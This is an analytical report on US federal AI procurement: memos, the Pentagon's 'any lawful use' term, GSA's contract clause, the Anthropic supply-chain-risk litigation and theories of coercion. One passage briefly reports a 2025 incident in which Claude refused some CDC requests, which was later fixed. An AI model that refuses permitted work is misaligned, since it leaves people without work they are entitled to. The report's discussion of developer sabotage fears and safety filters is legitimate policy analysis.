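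In December 2025, the budget office issued memo M-26-04, which tells agencies how to apply the order. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the memo's main requirements for suppliers as transparency, documentation and disclosure. For example, agencies must ask for a model's acceptable use policy and for documents that describe the model and its limitations. They must also give users a way to report biased answers. A developer can provide these documents without changing its model, and an agency can check that it received them far more easily than it can check that a model is neutral.

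### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term

The two April 2025 memos don't apply to national security systems, so the Pentagon sets many of its own terms. On 9 January 2026 it issued three memos, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as a plan to adopt AI at "wartime speed". In the memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days, by early July.

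An "any lawful use" term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The term applies only to the government's use, so the developer can keep its policy for other customers. But the developer can no longer promise that nobody may use its model for a purpose the policy forbids.

According to Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, the memo also gave the Pentagon 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The Pentagon also wanted to be able to deploy developers' latest models within 30 days of their public release. That demand might affect when developers schedule releases, but it does not require them to release anything.

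Even when a contract lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, the model may not fulfill every lawful request. Developers train models to refuse some requests and run filters that block others. The rest of the contract determines whether the supplier must remove these restrictions. GSA tried to settle the question for civilian agencies in March.

### How GSA's clause changed

On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the company's discretionary policies. GSA said this did not require a company to retrain its model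 or change its weights.

Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) explains that the ban on refusals would have affected filters and other safeguards that operate while a model is in use. A developer would therefore have had to turn off a filter that enforced its own policy. It might have been able to keep a refusal trained into the model, but the draft was unclear on this.

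The draft also banned any AI component that a non-American entity had made or controlled, which could have ruled out much open-source software. It asked suppliers to disclose whether they had changed their systems to comply with foreign or commercial rules, so a developer that had adjusted its model for European regulators would have had to tell GSA.

GSA normally accepts much of a supplier's standard licence agreement when it buys commercial products, but its draft AI clause did not mention such terms, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that GSA published the draft with an update to its catalogue rather than through formal rulemaking. Suppliers originally had two weeks to comment. After they objected, GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and left the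 clause out of the catalogue update.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June that removed the ban on refusals and replaced the "any lawful" licence with a narrower one. The new licence was limited to the purposes of each contract and to features that the supplier already sold commercially (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Suppliers would have to "maximize" their use of American models, with some room for foreign components.

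But the June draft was stricter about bias. It required suppliers to "ensure" that their models followed the unbiased AI principles, whereas in March GSA had asked for "commercial efforts" to do so. If a supplier failed to fix a problem after written notice, GSA could end the contract for cause and charge the supplier for removing the system.

Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer may not know that a federal contractor is using it. Nvidia argued that a company's obligations should depend on whether it handles government data, not on whether it made the model.

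GSA took much of this advice. In late September it issued the final wording as a "class deviation", an agency-wide departure from its published regulations. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

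The final version of the clause applies when the government buys AI, but generally not when a contractor uses AI internally. It mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. A supplier must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias or weakens safety guardrails. If GSA ends an order for cause, the supplier can be charged no more than 25% of the order's value for removing the system.

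GSA also kept broad powers to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use. It can suspend use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem. The clause also overrides a supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

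The table shows separately what each set of terms requires of the product sold to the government and how those terms affect the rest of the company.

| Terms | The government's product | Other products or conduct |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, April 2025 | Testing and human oversight of high-impact uses, mostly by the agency | None directly |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | Data that agencies can move; a preference for American AI | No training of commercial models on non-public government data without permission |
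| "Woke AI" order, July 2025, and M-26-04, December 2025 | Truthful, neutral answers; documents about the model | May affect everyone's model if the developer retrains it |
| Pentagon memo, January 2026 | Any lawful use; objectivity benchmarks; quick access to new models | The developer can't apply its usage policy to every customer |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on company policy; only American components | Disclosure of changes made to comply with foreign or commercial rules |
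| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | Reasonable efforts to be accurate; government testing; suspension at any time | Covers training, so it may affect everyone's model; binds subcontractors that handle government data |

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks the same day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had still kept three "red lines" against using the system for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

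The contract's limit on autonomous weapons is narrower than OpenAI's description of it. Its wording bars the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by changing its own policy.

The agreement also has technical safeguards. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as drones, and uses its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses). OpenAI can therefore see some misuse and perhaps block it without going to court. However, if it blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, the two sides could disagree about which of them had broken the contract.

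OpenAI changed the agreement within days, after critics said it could permit mass surveillance. Before the change, Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* had called OpenAI's claim about surveillance misleading at best. The new wording bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Notebookcheck reported that defence intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the system. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of the limits. OpenAI had published only extracts from the contract, and other terms could qualify them.

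xAI agreed in February to let the military use Grok on classified systems for all lawful purposes, and did not announce any limits like OpenAI's. In April the technology news site The Information reported that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Google's agreement reportedly states that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations, and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. A statement of what a product is intended for is a weak limit if the supplier can't enforce it.

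In May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

### The case for these terms and against them

The Pentagon's main argument for "any lawful use" is that military decisions should be made by officers, who answer to elected leaders and the law, rather than by a developer's employees, who answer to its owners. A company that makes fighter jets does not choose where the air force flies them, and officials see no reason to give an AI company more say. The comparison is imperfect because a developer often keeps running its model after the sale, while a jet's maker doesn't operate the jet. But this difference also strengthens the Pentagon's concern, since the developer may be able to stop the model from working.

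The Pentagon also needs the model to be reliable. A soldier who depends on it cannot wait for a company to decide whether a request breaks its usage policy, and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Negotiating exceptions with each developer would take time, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

A standard term also saves officials from having to learn every developer's policy, and it treats suppliers equally, so a company that accepts the term doesn't have to compete with one that got an exemption. The actual agreements are less equal. OpenAI kept control of its safety software, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request.

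Critics object that "lawful" is a poor standard for what the government may do with AI. The government's own lawyers usually make the first decision about what is lawful, often in secret. The law may also permit things that many people would want to forbid. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could make it much easier to combine such data into detailed profiles. Limits in a contract could cover these gaps until Congress acts, but they would depend on what private companies were willing to insist on.

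GSA's clause has also drawn complaints about vagueness. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that McSherry worries officials could use the phrase to reject a supplier whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, said the final clause leaves officials a little room to coerce a supplier, but much less than earlier drafts did.

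Others object to making AI policy through purchasing at all. Tillipman told Axios that the government needs the AI companies but is "trying to jam a lot of policy" into its contracts. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, sees this as part of a pattern in which an administration that opposes regulation has regulated AI by other means. Congress did not vote on the "any lawful use" term, and the Pentagon did not ask for public comment before Hegseth ordered officials to use it. GSA asked for comments on its version and dropped it three months later.

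## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

GSA dropped its "any lawful use" term after suppliers objected, but the Pentagon enforced its own. When Anthropic refused it in February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. He used two different laws, and two courts have reached opposite results. In August a judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation and found that Anthropic's speech had not caused it.

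### The negotiations

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic made a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

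The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude built for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two restrictions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

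In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a wider deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

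Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would interfere with military operations. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the 3 January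 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

The government never identified anything that Anthropic had done to stop a military operation.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the military, the military's partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude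 without the restrictions.

The two threats make more sense as bargaining tactics than as assessments of Claude, because one implied that it was too dangerous for the military to use and the other that it was too important to give up.

On 26 February Amodei said in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. But he allowed agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.

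About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that, read literally, covered even Amazon and Nvidia.

The paperwork followed the next week. On Monday 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memo on the risks of using Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

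### Two laws and two cases

Congress passed the first of the two laws, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two laws use similar language, but the 2018 Act is broader.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
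|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "manipulate" it, for example so as to deny its function |
| What the government can exclude | A supplier's technology from the Pentagon's national security systems | A supplier's information technology from an agency's purchases more generally |
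| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Much the same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | The agency must give advance notice, unless the need is urgent |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

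The last row shows why Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Under the 2018 Act, a supplier must file its challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). But an appeals court generally cannot be the first to hear other federal claims, according to Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026). Anthropic therefore challenged the two posts and the section 3252 designation in a district court in San Francisco.

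The courts' early rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the President's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that under the two rulings contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

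### Judge Lin's judgment

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. It could stop using Claude, and her order did not prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. But in her view the government had gone beyond its contracting power and used sovereign power when it tried to control who else could do business with the company.

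#### Retaliation

Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael's memo is stronger evidence because it was the official justification for the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

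The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin disagreed, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without troubling the Pentagon. The government's lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that if this was the real worry, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

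Lin also considered how the government had treated Anthropic afterwards. The Pentagon had kept negotiating, and in April senior White House officials had discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But the government might reasonably want Anthropic's help finding software flaws while refusing to use its model in weapons, so the Mythos talks are weaker evidence than the memo.

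#### The supposed danger

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not, and the government did not dispute the evidence. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, the model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it. Anthropic cannot update the model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

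The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden changes, but it conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin concluded that only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart. The government's lawyers had also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

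Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an "adversary" by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped several of the law's safeguards. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered such measures, and he did not discuss them in his letters to Congress. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

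#### Due process

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Lin found that Anthropic had such an interest because the government had both damaged its reputation and barred it from competing for federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued, so it had no chance to correct Michael's mistake about how Claude works.

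An emergency can justify acting before hearing from the company, but Lin found no emergency. The Pentagon had tested the models it was already using, and it decided when to install new ones. Lin relied heavily on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have let a company called Hesai respond before putting it on a list of Chinese military companies.

#### The ban on contractors' dealings

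The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and argued that the court should therefore not take his words literally. Lin answered that contractors had good reason to obey the order anyway, because the Pentagon could quietly stop buying from those that did not. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it.

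#### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic also argued that the President had no power to order every agency to stop using its technology. Lin rejected that claim because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She found his order unlawful because it was retaliatory and gave the company no chance to respond. A President who told agencies to drop an AI model for a legitimate reason, and followed a fair process, might therefore win in court.

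### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They reviewed only the designation under the 2018 Act.

#### The meaning of "manipulate"

The majority held that, under the 2018 Act, a supplier can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought only its actions mattered.

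Anthropic said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military has to keep replacing its models to stay current, which means continuing to trust whoever trains them. Lin had considered the same risk and thought the Pentagon could manage it by testing each version before installing it.

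At the oral argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer had said that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would not have removed Claude from products the Pentagon buys from other companies. The majority accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Lin had heard a similar argument about subcontractors, but noted that Michael's memo never mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors.

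#### Notice and speech

The Pentagon had said it didn't warn Anthropic in advance because the matter was urgent. It sent Anthropic a further notice with its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to change his mind on 3 June. The majority held that any mistake about the urgency was harmless, because Anthropic had now made its case and lost, so an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. It also rejected the due process claim, holding that the Pentagon's need to move quickly allowed it to hear from Anthropic afterwards.

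On speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's account of the timing. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025, even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI-powered weapons, but the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when the talks broke down. The majority read Hegseth's post as mainly a complaint about the refusal and gave little weight to its insults.

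#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled that the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of free speech. She argued that because "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her reading, it does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she reached the opposite conclusion.

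Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking a designation. If OpenAI's safety software blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, for example, the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI was manipulating its product to deny a function.

The majority's reading has some support in the text. Congress used "any person" and "manipulate" in the 2018 Act, where the earlier law has "an adversary" and "subvert". But every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's definition could cover all developers. Their main remaining protection is the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, which the majority did not apply strictly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary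 when Congress's own statements pointed to different threats.

### Where the courts disagree

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition, but that they did not control its own review of the 2018 Act. The same conduct can therefore be a supply chain risk under one law and not the other.

The majority and Lin disagree about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The timing does not settle the question, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government. The majority's best evidence is that the Pentagon tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic before the negotiations failed. Michael's email of 4 March also fits the majority's account better than Lin's, since it suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Anthropic to sign more than it wanted to punish the company.

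Lin's best evidence is the official memo, which listed Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason for the designation. The breadth of the President's and Hegseth's orders also supports her view, because the President had no obvious need to stop civilian agencies from using Claude if the Pentagon's only problem was a term in its own contract. Both courts could be partly right, since Lin was judging those orders as well as a designation, while the D.C. Circuit was judging only a designation.

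The two courts also assigned the burden of proof differently, which matters when officials have mixed motives. Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, she required the government to show that it would have taken them anyway. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

The courts also disagree about urgency. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond, but the D.C. Circuit did. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk yet ordered it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which weakens the case for urgency. But a military that depends on a product may need time to replace it even if the risk is real.

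The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. One of its lawyers argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic could answer that it disclosed its restrictions from the beginning, and that the Pentagon accepted them until it wanted new terms.

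### How contractors and customers reacted

Many companies began to distance themselves from Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than 100 business customers contacted it to ask what the government's actions meant for them. Law firms sent clients alerts, some of which suggested that Pentagon contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

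Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction had blocked most of the measures by then.

Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members had no clear guidance for products already made with the help of Anthropic's models. A company can stop using a chatbot fairly easily, but it may struggle to work out which parts of its software Claude wrote. The associations also feared that the government could treat their members the same way, without findings or a hearing.

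The D.C. Circuit's ruling revived these worries. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling concerned only the Pentagon's supply chain, so it did not require this. But a contractor may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it has kept Claude out of its Pentagon work. If enough contractors do this, they will bring about part of the ban that Lin struck down. The technology trade group CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

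### Where Anthropic stands now

Anthropic's position differs from one part of the government to another.

| Part of government | Position |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation. |
| Pentagon contractors | They may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. They may use it in other work and do business with Anthropic. |
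| Civilian agencies | They may use Claude, but nothing obliges them to. Lin's judgment bars them from carrying out the President's ban. |
| The White House | In April its officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and its budget office was reportedly preparing rules for agencies to use the model. |
| Commerce Department | It lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer. |
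| FTC | It is investigating Anthropic, along with other AI companies, over consumer protection. |

The Pentagon may have been inconsistent. News reports in April said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos.

Both cases could continue for years. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August judgment provided for a permanent injunction, and she refused the government's request to delay it for a week.

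On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost before a three-judge panel. The full court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that this record makes a rehearing likely. If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon would lose its remaining designation, and the judges would not need to decide whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

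## When does a condition become coercion?

The two courts that ruled on Anthropic disagreed about why the Pentagon had excluded the company, but neither doubted that the Pentagon may buy its AI elsewhere. Losing a customer can ruin a company even if nobody coerced it. Philosophers have tried since the 1960s to say what else coercion requires, and judges have developed their own tests for pressure from officials. The judges' tests overlap only partly with the philosophers' accounts, because most of the tests protect only speech.

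### Offers, threats and baselines

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the terms of the modern debate. Nozick distinguished offers from threats by comparing a proposal with a baseline, meaning how things would go without it. An offer would make a person who accepts it better off than the baseline, and a threat would make a person who refuses worse off. A mugger makes a threat because, without the mugger, the victim would keep both wallet and life.

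The baseline is often unclear. Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day. One morning the owner proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. That is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner owes the slave, which is never to beat him. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* calls these the predicted and moral baselines. Nozick used whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer, here the moral one, so the owner is making a threat.

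Nozick also thought that coercion happens only if the victim gives in. On that view, Hegseth threatened Anthropic in February but did not coerce it, because the company refused.

The predicted baseline has another problem, which *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, credits to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he has only made them a less attractive offer.

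Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on the moral baseline. In his account, a proposal coerces people if it threatens to leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no acceptable choice but to give in. If only one bank will lend to a company, the company may have no acceptable choice but to pay a high interest rate. The bank still hasn't coerced it, because nobody had a duty to lend. Wertheimer also allowed for several baselines and thought the right one depended on what was at issue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. A judge deciding whether to cancel a contract may therefore need a different baseline from a voter deciding whether officials behaved badly.

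### The baseline when the government is the buyer

Suppose a company has sold AI to an agency for five years. The company has hired staff with security clearances and now gets 60% of its revenue from the agency. The agency says it will renew the contract only if the company drops a restriction on how the AI can be used. This is a threat by the predicted baseline, because the company expected a renewal, but an offer by the moral baseline, because the agency owes the company nothing once the contract ends.

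The government can argue that, like Frankfurt's merchant, a customer who starts asking for more has only made a worse offer. The company can answer that it has almost no other buyers for some products, such as software for classified networks. It can add that officials are spending public money and should not be as free as a private customer to act capriciously.

Courts have settled part of this argument. No company has a right to win a contract, but each has a right "to be considered for government contracts in common with all other persons", a phrase the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in Anthropic's case. The legal baseline is therefore a fair chance at the work. An agency puts a company below that baseline if it bars the company from competing, but not if it simply picks a rival.

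Dependence on a government benefit seldom makes a condition unlawful by itself. The size of a benefit has mattered to the Supreme Court mainly when the federal government puts conditions on money for states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of a state's highway money if the state let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it held that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid by threatening to withhold all their existing Medicaid money, which made up over 10% of an average state's budget. Those rulings rest on the independence of states, so a company that gets most of its revenue from the Pentagon can't rely on them.

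Coercion can also be judged by what the coercer does. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Scott Anderson points out that most accounts since Nozick's have concentrated instead on how the victim's situation changes. Focusing on the coercer suits government rather well, because an agency can decline to buy as any customer can, but it uses a power no customer has when it threatens to prosecute. Judge Lin made much the same distinction in Anthropic's case, between contracting power and sovereign power.

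### Economic duress

Contract law has a version of Wertheimer's two conditions. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a party can cancel a contract for duress if it proves that:

1. the other side made an improper threat;
2. the threat caused it to agree;
3. it had no reasonable alternative.

In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral was making radar sets for the Navy with gears it bought from Austin. Austin stopped deliveries and demanded that Loral pay more and give it a second order. Loral asked other approved suppliers, but none could deliver in time, so it agreed. New York's highest court held that this was duress because Austin had threatened to break a contract it had already signed. If Austin had only asked a high price for the second order, Loral would have had no claim of duress.

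Even a threat to do something lawful can be improper, for example if one side uses its power for illegitimate ends and gets unfair terms as a result. But a company that claims duress against the federal government has to show that the government's wrongful conduct caused its predicament. Courts have repeatedly said that hard bargaining does not count, even if the company stands to lose a lot of money.

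The government once made the same argument against a supplier. In *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942), it tried to avoid paying profits it had agreed to during the First World War, saying that the shipbuilder had exploited its urgent need for ships. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because the government could have taken over the shipyards. Officials who can invoke the Defense Production Act would have similar trouble claiming that an AI developer had forced them to accept its usage policy.

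Duress is a ground for cancelling a contract, so it is of little use to a developer that refuses to sign one. A developer that signs has to object promptly, because a court may treat months of performance as acceptance.

### Pressure through third parties

Many of the leading cases on official coercion involve officials who tried to silence one party by pressuring another. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a distributor lists of books it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anybody, but it mentioned in its letters that it recommended prosecutions, and a police officer would visit afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor returned books to their publishers. The Supreme Court held that the commission had set up a system of informal censorship, and did not believe that the distributor had cooperated voluntarily.

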